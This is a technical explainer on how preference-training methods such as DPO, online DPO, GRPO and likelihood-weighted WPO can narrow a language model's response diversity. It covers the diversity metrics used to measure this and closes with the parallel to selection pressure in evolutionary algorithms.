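# Loss of response diversity when preference training favours a model's own outputs

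## Preference training and the measurement of response diversity

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. People or other models compare responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. This usually makes models more helpful, but it also tends to make them less varied, so they give fewer different answers to a repeated prompt. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, trace this loss through several training stages and note that earlier studies attributed it to different methods.

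A model asked "How should I spend a free afternoon?" 100 times might suggest a walk 50 times, a novel 30 times, a phone call to an old friend 15 times and baking bread 5 times. All four are reasonable suggestions. After preference training, the counts might be 90, 8, 2 and 0. Someone who asks once will probably not notice the change, but if a million people ask, about 900,000 will get the walk, including most of those for whom baking bread would have been better.

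A mode is a group of responses that share one approach, viewpoint or solution, so the model began with four modes and ended with three, one of them dominant. A large drop in this variety is called diversity collapse. The question is what training does to the rarer good modes, and how much the outcome depends on training with responses the model already tends to produce.

### From a language model to a trained policy

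A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a probability distribution over responses. Diversity is a property of this distribution, so one response reveals very little about it. Users can change diversity without any training by raising or lowering the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities.

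Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before any comparisons of responses. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. The fine-tuned model then normally serves as the reference model, a fixed model against which developers measure how far the policy has moved in later stages.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard next steps. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to a prompt and a labeller marks the better one, which yields a preference pair: a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. To turn such marks into scores, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r$ and that

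$$\Pr(y_1\text{ beats }y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half of their comparisons. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. A reward model is a network fitted to many pairs by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, which pushes winners' scores above losers'. This matters for diversity because the rewards don't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half the labellers love walks and hate baking while the other half feel the reverse, a response about walks and one about baking get equal rewards, as they would if no labeller had a preference.

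Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over those same responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when the policy puts probability where the reference model put little. The KL strength $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and to maintain diversity by preventing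 collapse onto single high-reward answers. The claim about diversity is an expectation about the objective, not a measurement.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. This is the target distribution, the one that perfect optimization would reach:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

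Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss made only of probabilities that the two models can supply:

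$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The update is strongest where the policy, compared with the reference model, still favours the loser, and it weakens as the winner's relative probability grows. The probability of a response that appears in no pair also changes, because probabilities must sum to one and all responses share one network, but no comparison determines whether it rises or falls.

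### Where the responses come from

The origin of the pairs therefore matters. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained (the policy). Off-policy data come from other models, people or an earlier version of the model. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain that sampling new responses during training takes more resources than using other models' responses, but that the latter often gives worse results because those responses differ from what the policy would produce. Their method, weighted preference optimization (WPO), keeps the off-policy pairs and gives more weight to those whose responses are likely under the current policy. Here, "on-policy emphasis" refers to both sampling from the current policy and weighting pairs in this way.

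The distinction between on-policy and off-policy data is not sharp. In the original DPO recipe, the pairs come from the reference model, which is also the policy's starting point, so the data start on-policy and become less so as training changes the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, shows the effect with a simpler method, fine-tuning on correct sampled answers. Sampling from the initial model and from the current one gave similar results early in training, but later the current model's samples were clearly better. Developers therefore have a good practical reason to want on-policy data, whatever its effect on response diversity.

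The same work introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples and compares responses during training. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments, and scores them. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The update then raises the probability of tokens in above-average responses and lowers it for those in below-average ones. A cap limits how much credit a single update can give for a change in a token's probability, and a KL penalty discourages divergence from the reference model. If one response in a group of four scores 1 and the others 0, their normalized scores are +1.73 and −0.58 respectively. If all four score the same, the rewards have no effect on the update. Because GRPO evaluates each response relative to others in its group,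 it often uses far more samples per prompt than related methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

Large groups help rare modes only up to a point. A suggestion that the policy makes 5 times in 100 is missing from about 4% of groups of 64, but one that it makes once in 1,000 is missing from about 94% of them. The reward cannot favour a suggestion in a group where it does not appear.

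### One prompt or many

Diversity for one prompt is the variety among several responses to the same prompt, while diversity across prompts is the variety among responses to different prompts. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, separate the two because research on chat models had traditionally taken one response per test prompt and scored the whole collection. That score can be high even if a model gives every user the same answer to a question, as long as its answers to different questions differ. Conversely, a model that picks at random from five stock replies, whatever the prompt, gives varied responses to each prompt but is repetitive overall. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) accordingly treats the two as complementary. Whether rare answers to a question survive is a matter of diversity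 for one prompt, which researchers usually score prompt by prompt and then average.

### How to put a number on variety

If responses can be sorted into modes with known shares $p_i$, the natural measure of diversity is the entropy $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$. Its exponential, $e^H$, is an effective number of modes, equal to 4 when four modes are equally common and to 1 when only one is left. For the free-afternoon model, this number falls from 3.1 before training to 1.5 after. Sorting the responses is difficult, but it is necessary because entropy over exact strings would count every paraphrase as a new answer.

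The older measures do something similar at the level of words. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) proposed a way of choosing responses so that chat models would give fewer stock replies such as "I don't know". To measure the variety of the output, they counted its different single words (distinct-1) or two-word sequences (distinct-2) and divided by the total number of words. These are the simplest distinct n-gram measures, where an n-gram is a run of n words.

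Such counts miss differences in meaning, as two small sets of answers to the afternoon prompt show. The first set is "Go walking", "Take a stroll", "Wander about outdoors" and "Stretch your legs outside", which all suggest a walk. The second is "Go walking", "Read a novel", "Phone an old friend" and "Bake some bread", which suggest four different activities. Each set has twelve words, none repeated, so the counts are the same for both.

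| Measure | Four ways to say "walk" | Four different suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Vendi score | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Contradiction-based score | −12 | 0 |

The last three rows use assumed judgments of meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network assigns to a text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The similarity is assumed to be 0.9 for every pair in the first set and 0.1 for every pair in the second. Mean embedding distance is one minus the average similarity.

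The Vendi score (Friedman and Dieng, 2022, *The Vendi Score*) converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs. The similarities of $n$ responses form an $n\times n$ matrix $K$, with ones on the diagonal, and the score is $\exp(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i)$, where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. The eigenvalues sum to one and replace the mode shares used in ordinary entropy, so the responses don't have to be sorted into modes first. For the first set, the eigenvalues are 0.925 and three times 0.025, which gives a score of 1.4. Identical responses give exactly 1, and $n$ responses with nothing in common give $n$. This scale is easier to read than an average distance. For a large sample with 2, 4 or 8 equally common and wholly dissimilar modes, the Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8, while the average dissimilarity is 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875.

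Contradiction-based scores use a classifier that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst run it on every pair of responses in both directions, assign +1 for a contradiction, 0 for neutral and −1 for an entailment, and sum the results. Four paraphrases that all entail each other score −12. The four different suggestions score 0 because they are compatible, as a person can read a novel and also bake bread. The score is better suited to prompts where good answers conflict, such as whether to rent or buy a home.

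To test how well these measures track differences in meaning, Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had crowdworkers write sets of replies in varied wording, with either high or low variety of content. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", the replies in one set ranged from everything to nothing, while another set consisted of five ways of saying "not much". On such dialogue sets, distinct n-grams had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the intended variety, according to figures collected by Stasaski and Hearst. One embedding measure reached 0.59, a contradiction score that takes the classifier's confidence into account reached 0.62, and human raters reached 0.63, though the margins of error for these three overlapped. When the variety came from changing a model's temperature instead, distinct n-grams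 reached 0.89. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes wording. The risk for preference training is that a word-based score can hold steady or rise while variety of meaning falls, as Karouzos and colleagues observed.

Embedding-based measures of diversity also have limits. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of them on collections that differed only in the number of categories (variety), how evenly items filled them (balance) or how far apart the categories lay (disparity). No measure responded to only one of these properties. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular choice, did worse than several alternatives, including the Vendi score, and its performance on real text changed with the embedding model. The collections contained 10,000 sentences each, so the ranking may not hold for 16 responses to one prompt. Still,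 a collapse that appears under only one measure and one embedding model is somewhat suspect. Agreement between mean distance and the Vendi score adds little evidence when both are calculated from the same similarities.

Where a program can check answers, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n\ge k$ samples per problem, counting the $c$ correct ones and averaging

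$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

over problems. Consider two models facing two problems. One model solves each problem in half of its attempts; the other always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At $k=10$ the first model reaches 99.9% and the second is still at 50%. Variety between attempts is what pays off at large $k$, and Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models rose from 0.2 at $k=1$ to 0.8 at $k=100$.

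Researchers who study reasoning often treat a fall in pass@k at large $k$ as a sign of lost diversity, but pass@k measures diversity only indirectly. A model that always produces the same correct proof has a perfect pass@k and no variety. This is one reason why *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also counts the different answers that a model gives to each question.

### Removing bad answers and narrowing among good ones

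Preference training is meant to remove some diversity. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to identify the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers. Training improves quality when it moves probability from bad answers to good ones, and it causes narrowing when it concentrates probability on fewer of the good answers. A diversity score over all responses does not distinguish these two effects.

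Suppose a model solves a geometry problem correctly in 8 of 16 attempts, 4 times by algebra and 4 times with a diagram, and its 8 wrong answers are all wrong in different ways. After training, it might produce 16 correct answers, either 8 by each method or all 16 by algebra. Overall diversity drops a great deal in both cases, but only the second loses a good method along with the errors.

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separate the diversity lost by filtering out incorrect responses from the narrowing of correct ones. They compute mean embedding distance over all 16 responses and again over only the correct ones, and count the part of the fall that remains among the correct responses as narrowing. That part ranged from under 10% on one set of programming problems to 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, so the loss of diversity is not, in general, purely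 quality control or purely damage.

Without an answer key, separating quality control from narrowing depends on someone's judgment of quality, and judgments of quality and variety affect each other. In pilot studies, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but poor. Automatic scores can err in the opposite direction, because, as *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out, a random handful of sentences looks diverse in both wording and content. On contested moral or political questions, people also disagree about which answers are bad, and therefore about where quality control ends and narrowing begins.

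### Two claims about on-policy emphasis

One concern about on-policy emphasis is that it narrows the model's output. Responses that are already common supply most of the comparisons or carry most of the weight. Training makes the good ones more common still, so they supply even more of the next round. A fair test has to vary the source or weighting of the data and hold the rest fixed, because the fine-tuning data, the reward and the KL strength could each narrow the output on its own.

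The other claim is that narrowing makes training settle too early. Once a mode no longer appears in the samples, training can no longer favour it, even if it was better, so the policy may end up with a worse response than it could have reached. Researchers in evolutionary computation, the study of search algorithms that repeatedly copy and vary the best candidates in a population, have long dealt with a similar failure called premature convergence.

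The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because a policy might lose variety simply by finding the best response, or might rediscover lost modes later. Even then, the loss of variety would matter to users, since a million people could all get the same suggestion for their free afternoon.

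## How preference methods give more weight to a model's own outputs

Online DPO and reinforcement learning emphasise on-policy outputs by sampling from the current policy, while WPO does so by weighting existing pairs. Both approaches can give the same emphasis in theory, but WPO's weighting is much weaker in practice.

### Sampling new pairs from the current model

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, describe two gaps between a fixed preference dataset and the policy: one exists from the start if a different model wrote the responses, and the other opens as training changes the policy. Their remedy is to collect the pairs during training, in a loop:

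1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
2. Ask a larger language model which response is better.
3. Apply a DPO update to the resulting pair.
4. Repeat with the updated policy.

The update treats the two responses as fixed data, so it does not account for how changing the policy changes the responses sampled at the next step.

Developers can update the response generator less often than the model being trained. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues copy the trained model into the generator every $s$ updates. Setting $s=1$ gives online DPO, and never copying gives offline DPO. Values of 5, 10 and 100 gave "semi-online" versions that performed about as well as the online one. Iterative DPO usually has a longer gap between copies, often a full pass over the data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling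 Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests a version in which the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, the highest-scoring one becomes the preferred response, and the updated model writes the responses for the next round.

The rule for forming pairs also matters. For open-ended prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. For mathematics problems, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one and skipped any problem where the sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect, which removed roughly half of the problems from each batch. Once a policy always solves a problem, that problem produces no more pairs, so training on it stops favouring one correct method over another. Best-against-worst pairing continues to produce pairs even when every response is good, because the reward model still scores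 some responses higher than others.

Some methods use the model's own output only as the losing response. In Self-Play Fine-Tuning, which Zhou and colleagues describe among the forerunners of WPO, a human-written response always wins and one from the model's previous version always loses. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a method for teaching models facts, starts from a similar design, with a reference answer as the winner and a sample from the reference model as the loser. It warns that DPO lowers the probability of the sampled response even when that response is right. A good but unusual answer can therefore lose because the model wrote it.

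"Self-play" can also mean training in which the policy generates both responses and a preference model picks the winner. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) connects this kind of training to game theory, where the goal is a policy that no rival would beat more than half the time. Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO also sample from the policy, so on average each response contributes to the update in proportion to its probability.

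Suppose a teacher asks a model how to learn the names of thirty new pupils. The model suggests a seating plan with probability 0.60, photo flashcards with probability 0.05, and waiting with probability 0.35. The seating plan and the flashcards are equally good, and waiting is bad advice. If the algorithm samples two responses independently, 42% of pairs contain the seating plan and waiting (2 × 0.60 × 0.35), and only 3.5% contain flashcards and waiting. The seating plan therefore has twelve times as many chances as the flashcards to be preferred over waiting.

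Taking the best of 16 samples doesn't remove this imbalance. Flashcards have a 56% chance of appearing at least once in the 16. But if the judge rates both good suggestions equally, and random differences in wording decide which response scores highest, flashcards win only about one time in 13, which is their share of the good responses.

### What the judges never see

If flashcards never appear in the samples, neither a better judge nor a better way of choosing among the samples would increase their weight. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active and random selection of pairs in online DPO and finds little advantage in active selection. Both methods choose from candidates generated by the current policy.

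The sampling settings can shrink the pool further. Developers often lower the temperature and use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen probability. For part of their data, Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. Suppose a single token decided between the teacher's three possible answers. The lower temperature would cut flashcards from 5% to about 2%. Top-p sampling would then remove them, because the other two answers would already cover 98%. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut, which avoids this problem but doesn't make rare responses any more common.

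The same limit applies when people judge the responses. *The Diversity Problem in Preference Learning*, a 2026 blog post, discusses compar:IA, a French government project that has collected over 250,000 preference votes on model responses. Voters almost never see rare solutions, so the votes over-represent common patterns before any training begins. According to the post, common solutions may be common because they are better, but probably no one has checked.

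A reward model can extend preference training to responses unlike any that a person has judged, but its scores for them may be wrong. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in standard RLHF the reward model learns only from the fine-tuned model's responses, then scores responses from a policy that moves steadily away from them. They show that even unlimited data from the fine-tuned model would not generally fix this, because the reward model that best fits those responses may not be the best fit for the later ones.

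Responses from outside the policy can add modes that the policy would never sample. Zhou and colleagues combined five responses from their own model with one from GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger OpenAI model, and called the result hybrid data. Similarly, the second round of DPO for Microsoft's Phi-4 used responses from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself, with GPT-4o as the judge (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024).

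### How WPO derives its weights

To derive WPO, Zhou and colleagues treat the dataset as a lookup table that gives the recorded preference for a prompt and two responses, if there is one. They then imagine picking a prompt at random, sampling two responses from the current policy, and keeping the pair only if the table contains it.

Almost every attempt would fail, because the policy would have to reproduce two stored responses word for word. With unlimited attempts, though, each stored pair would turn up at a rate proportional to $\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$. Nobody has to carry out the sampling. Multiplying each pair's loss by that product has the same effect as running DPO on the imagined dataset:

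$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma(\Delta)\big],\qquad w(x,y)=\pi(y\mid x).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the expression inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss. The weights change with the policy, but the training code treats them as constants within each update. Without this stop-gradient, the optimizer could reduce the loss by making both responses less likely, which would shrink the pair's weight without teaching the policy which response is better.

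In the teacher's case, the pair of seating plan and waiting gets a weight of 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21, and the pair of flashcards and waiting gets 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175. The first weight is 12 times the second, the same ratio as with sampling. The objective determines whether such a gap changes the end point of training or only how fast the policy gets there.

The ratio between the weights can also grow. If training moved the three probabilities to 0.90, 0.03 and 0.07, the weights would be 0.063 and 0.0021, a ratio of 30. But both weights would be lower than before, because waiting would have become rare. Weighting by the product therefore reduces the influence of pairs that contain the bad response as that response becomes less likely.

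Ackermann and colleagues object that the product is the wrong correction for most datasets. Suppose the pairs came from an initial policy $\pi_1$. To make them stand in for samples from the current policy $\pi$, each pair needs the weight

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

This weight matches WPO's, up to a constant, only if $\pi_1$ made all responses equally likely. Otherwise WPO counts likelihood twice, once in how often a response appears in the data and again in the weight. For example, if the teacher's pairs came from the current model, the seating plan would beat waiting in twelve times as many pairs as flashcards did, and WPO would also give each of those pairs twelve times the weight. The seating plan's wins would then have 144 times the total weight of the flashcards' wins, although the correct weight for every pair would be 1. Ackermann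 and colleagues accept the product as a reasonable choice when the policy that produced the data is unknown.

### Why the practical weights are much milder

Exact probabilities don't work for real responses, which run to hundreds of tokens. Their probabilities are tiny and differ enormously from one response to another. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a length-normalized weight,

$$w(x,y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big),$$

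where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

If two preferred responses have average token log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.0, their weights are 0.61 and 0.37. When each is paired with the same rejected response, that response's weight cancels out of the comparison, and the first pair counts 1.65 times as much as the second. If both preferred responses had 100 tokens, their exact probabilities would differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, and weighting by those probabilities could let a single pair dominate a whole batch. The weights that Zhou and colleagues used in practice therefore vary far less than the weights in their derivation.

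Length normalization may reduce the weight of rare ideas even less. Suppose the seating-plan and flashcard responses each have 50 tokens and differ in likelihood only at the token that introduces the suggestion, where the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.05. The ratio of the two weights is then the fiftieth root of 12, or about 1.05. A rare suggestion in familiar wording therefore loses almost no weight, while a response whose wording is unusual throughout loses much more. Length-normalized weights thus probably fall more for an unfamiliar style than for an unfamiliar mode.

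One more adjustment deals with the policy's confidence. On some prompts the policy has many plausible ways to continue, so even its own samples have low token probabilities. Plain length-normalized weights would shift training away from those prompts, which are often the ones where variety matters most. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by dividing each token's probability by a measure of how confident the policy is at that point:

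- **Greedy alignment** divides by the probability of the most likely token.
- **Sampled alignment** divides by the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, which is the average probability of a token that the policy samples.

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, greedy alignment divides each probability by 0.5 and sampled alignment divides each by 0.38. The token with probability 0.3 then has a weight of 0.60 under greedy alignment and 0.79 under sampled alignment. If ten tokens each have a probability of 0.1, both methods divide by 0.1 and every token has a weight of 1, so spreading probability evenly over many tokens no longer lowers their weights. Alignment does not change the ratio between the weights of two tokens at the same point in a response, so an unusual choice still counts for less than an obvious one. It brings the weights of the policy's own samples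 closer together, which also limits the double counting that Ackermann and colleagues describe.

### What the WPO experiments measured

Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on models that have long been surpassed, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares responses to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The figures below are win rates, adjusted for the judge's bias towards long responses and averaged over five training runs. The off-policy data consisted of about 63,000 pairs from other models.

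| Starting model and data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-base 7B, off-policy | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, off-policy | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral-base 7B, hybrid | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, hybrid | 44.2% | 45.8% |

Adding more pairs to the hybrid data raised the Llama result to 48.6%. With a stronger starting model, Gemma-2-9b-it, and a different reward model, WPO reached 76.7%. On MT-bench, a set of 80 harder questions, the methods had similar average scores. In direct comparisons on off-policy data, however, WPO beat DPO about 60% of the time with Mistral and 58% with Llama.

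Much of WPO's gain over DPO came from the alignment step. In the off-policy test with Mistral, DPO scored 20.6%. WPO scored 22.0% with length-normalized weights and no alignment, 23.0% with greedy alignment, and 24.4% with sampled alignment, which treats the policy's own samples most evenly. WPO's results also held steady over five passes through the data, while DPO's fell sharply after two.

On six other tests, which covered knowledge and reasoning, WPO's average score was slightly below DPO's in all four settings. In the hybrid setting with Llama, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 75.1% with DPO and 66.7% with WPO. Ackermann and colleagues later compared the methods on summarization and chat. In their main results, WPO was ahead of DPO in three of six comparisons and behind in three, by about 3 points at most in either direction, although they described it as a consistent improvement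 on DPO.

Zhou and colleagues measured the quality of responses but not their diversity. None of their benchmarks compares several responses to the same prompt, so a higher win rate could come from a policy that keeps all its good modes or from one that keeps only the most common. The experiments show that likelihood weights can improve quality, but they provide no evidence on whether the weights reduce diversity.

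### The case for on-policy emphasis

The main argument for on-policy data is that they contain the model's actual errors. If a model would give some piece of bad advice once in a billion responses, lowering that probability helps almost nobody. Advice to wait is well worth correcting, because the teacher would hear it 35% of the time. This argument supports using losing responses that the model is likely to produce, but it gives little reason to require that winning responses be likely too.

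Zhou and colleagues tested the two roles separately. Weighting pairs only by the loser's likelihood worked about as well as the full method. Weighting them only by the winner's likelihood did worse than the full method and, in most settings, worse than plain DPO. This is encouraging for diversity, because the loser's likelihood did more for quality in these tests, and weighting by it alone doesn't favour common winners. With loser-only weights, the teacher's two pairs both get 0.35, because both contain the same bad advice, and the penalty on the rare good suggestion disappears. The result covers only two models and quality benchmarks, so it is promising but needs more testing.

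*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which aims to reduce hallucination in models that interpret images, argues that winners also need to be on-policy, meaning that the reference model gives them more than a negligible probability. It argues that as this probability approaches zero, the winner's implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ goes to infinity and the DPO update vanishes. But this holds only if the policy's own probability stays well above zero. DPO normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so the ratio is 1 and the implicit reward is zero, however unlikely the winner is. The update is then at half its maximum strength, and it fades after training has raised the winner's probability far above its starting value relative to the loser's.

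A stronger argument for fresh samples concerns responses that no preference pair covers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The DPO loss is lowest when the rejected answer has zero probability, and the remaining probability can be split between the other two in almost any way. Training could move most of it to an answer that nobody has judged. If the developers keep sampling from the policy, that answer soon appears, and a judge can reject it if it is bad. Fresh samples therefore protect against this accidental drift, even though they rarely contain the least likely responses.

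Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, use prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, to explain why on-policy data works well. They argue that training should reflect what people perceive a model to be capable of. On-policy samples match this perception better than arbitrary offline data does, but imperfectly, because people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate that of typical ones. By this reasoning, copying the policy's own probabilities exactly would give too much weight to typical responses. The theory assumes that people misperceive model outputs in the same way as gambles for money, which Liu and colleagues do not test directly.

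Whatever the explanation, win rates have generally favoured on-policy data over off-policy data, though not for every model.

### Weighted variants since 2025

Liu and colleagues turned their theory into two changes that work with DPO, GRPO and other losses. They copy the policy into the reference model at regular intervals, and they stop a token from contributing to the update when the ratio of its probabilities under the two models leaves a set range. With these changes, offline data matched online data in their instruction-following tests, provided that the offline data was first chosen to have a high enough average token likelihood under the initial reference model.

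Ackermann and colleagues apply their corrected weights to the reward model instead of the policy. As the policy changes, they retrain the reward model on the original pairs and give more weight to those the current policy is likely to produce. Here too the practical version is much milder than the theory, because they raise the probability ratio to the power of 0.001 to keep the weights stable. This turns a ratio of $e^{100}$ into about 1.1. In a summarization test with one training run per method, standard reinforcement learning won 59.6% of comparisons with the reference summaries and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the anchor of the KL penalty to a more recent policy without reweighting gave 67.5%.

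In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), Vu, Zhao and Wang used DPO and WPO to train a speech model to prefer human recordings to its own output. The two methods gave similar results. The word error rate rose from 3.9% before training to 4.6% after DPO and 4.8% after WPO. When they reduced $\beta$, which sets the KL strength, from 0.1 to 0.01, the rates rose to 29.8% for DPO and 25.6% for WPO, so the KL strength mattered far more than the weighting.

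Vu and colleagues also describe the weight $4s(1-s)$, where the score $s$ compares the average token likelihood of a preferred response with that of the model's own sample and has a maximum of 1. A response with $s=0.5$ gets full weight, while responses with $s=0.1$ and $s=0.9$ both get 0.36. A response at least as likely as the model's own sample gets no weight. Unlike WPO, this rule gives the most weight to examples that are moderately unfamiliar to the model.

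Other methods ignore likelihood and weight by quality. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards from an AI judge to weight responses in supervised fine-tuning, and reports better results than online training on the judge's preferences. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers route planning and similar problems, where a program can score every solution exactly. It gives a pair of solutions more weight when the gap between their scores is larger. A rare solution that is much better than the other in its pair therefore gets more weight than a common one that is only slightly better, but the policy still has to sample the rare solution first.

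## Selection pressure, premature convergence and niching in evolutionary algorithms

Any method that trains on its own samples can favour only what it has already produced. Evolutionary algorithms have the same limitation, and researchers have studied its effects since the 1970s. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, for example 200 possible routes for a delivery van. A fitness function scores each candidate, and here it would give shorter routes higher scores. The algorithm then repeats a loop:

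1. Selection copies some of the candidates, favouring the fitter ones.
2. Variation alters the copies, either through small random changes (mutation) or by combining parts of two candidates (crossover).
3. The new candidates replace some or all of the old ones.

In the simplest designs, each pass replaces the whole population and counts as one generation. Selection only changes how many copies of each existing route the population holds, so once the last copy of a route is gone, only variation can bring it back. Most mutations are small and produce routes close to those still in the population.

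### How quickly the best candidate takes over

Selection pressure is how strongly an algorithm favours fitter candidates when choosing which to copy. One measure is takeover time, the number of generations the best candidate needs to fill the population when only selection acts. *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg and Deb, 1991) derives growth equations and takeover times for several common schemes.

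Proportionate selection copies each candidate with a probability proportional to its fitness. If a type with fitness $f_i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the population, and the average fitness is $\bar f$, its expected share in the next generation is $p_i f_i/\bar f$. After $t$ generations it is

$$p_i(t)=\frac{p_i(0)\,f_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,f_j^{\,t}}.$$

With two types, each generation therefore multiplies the ratio of their shares by the ratio of their fitnesses. Starting from a single copy among 200, a type that is 1.5 times as fit as its rival needs about 26 generations to reach 199 copies. If it is only 1% fitter, it needs about 1,060. Proportionate selection weakens as candidates become similar in fitness, which usually happens late in a search. Its strength also depends on the scale of the scores, because adding 1,000 to every score would make all candidates look nearly equal.

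The other common schemes use only the order of the candidates. Linear ranking sorts them and gives each a chance of selection that falls steadily from best to worst. Tournament selection draws $s$ candidates at random, copies the best, and repeats until the new population is full. Truncation selection discards everything below a cut-off and copies from the rest at random.

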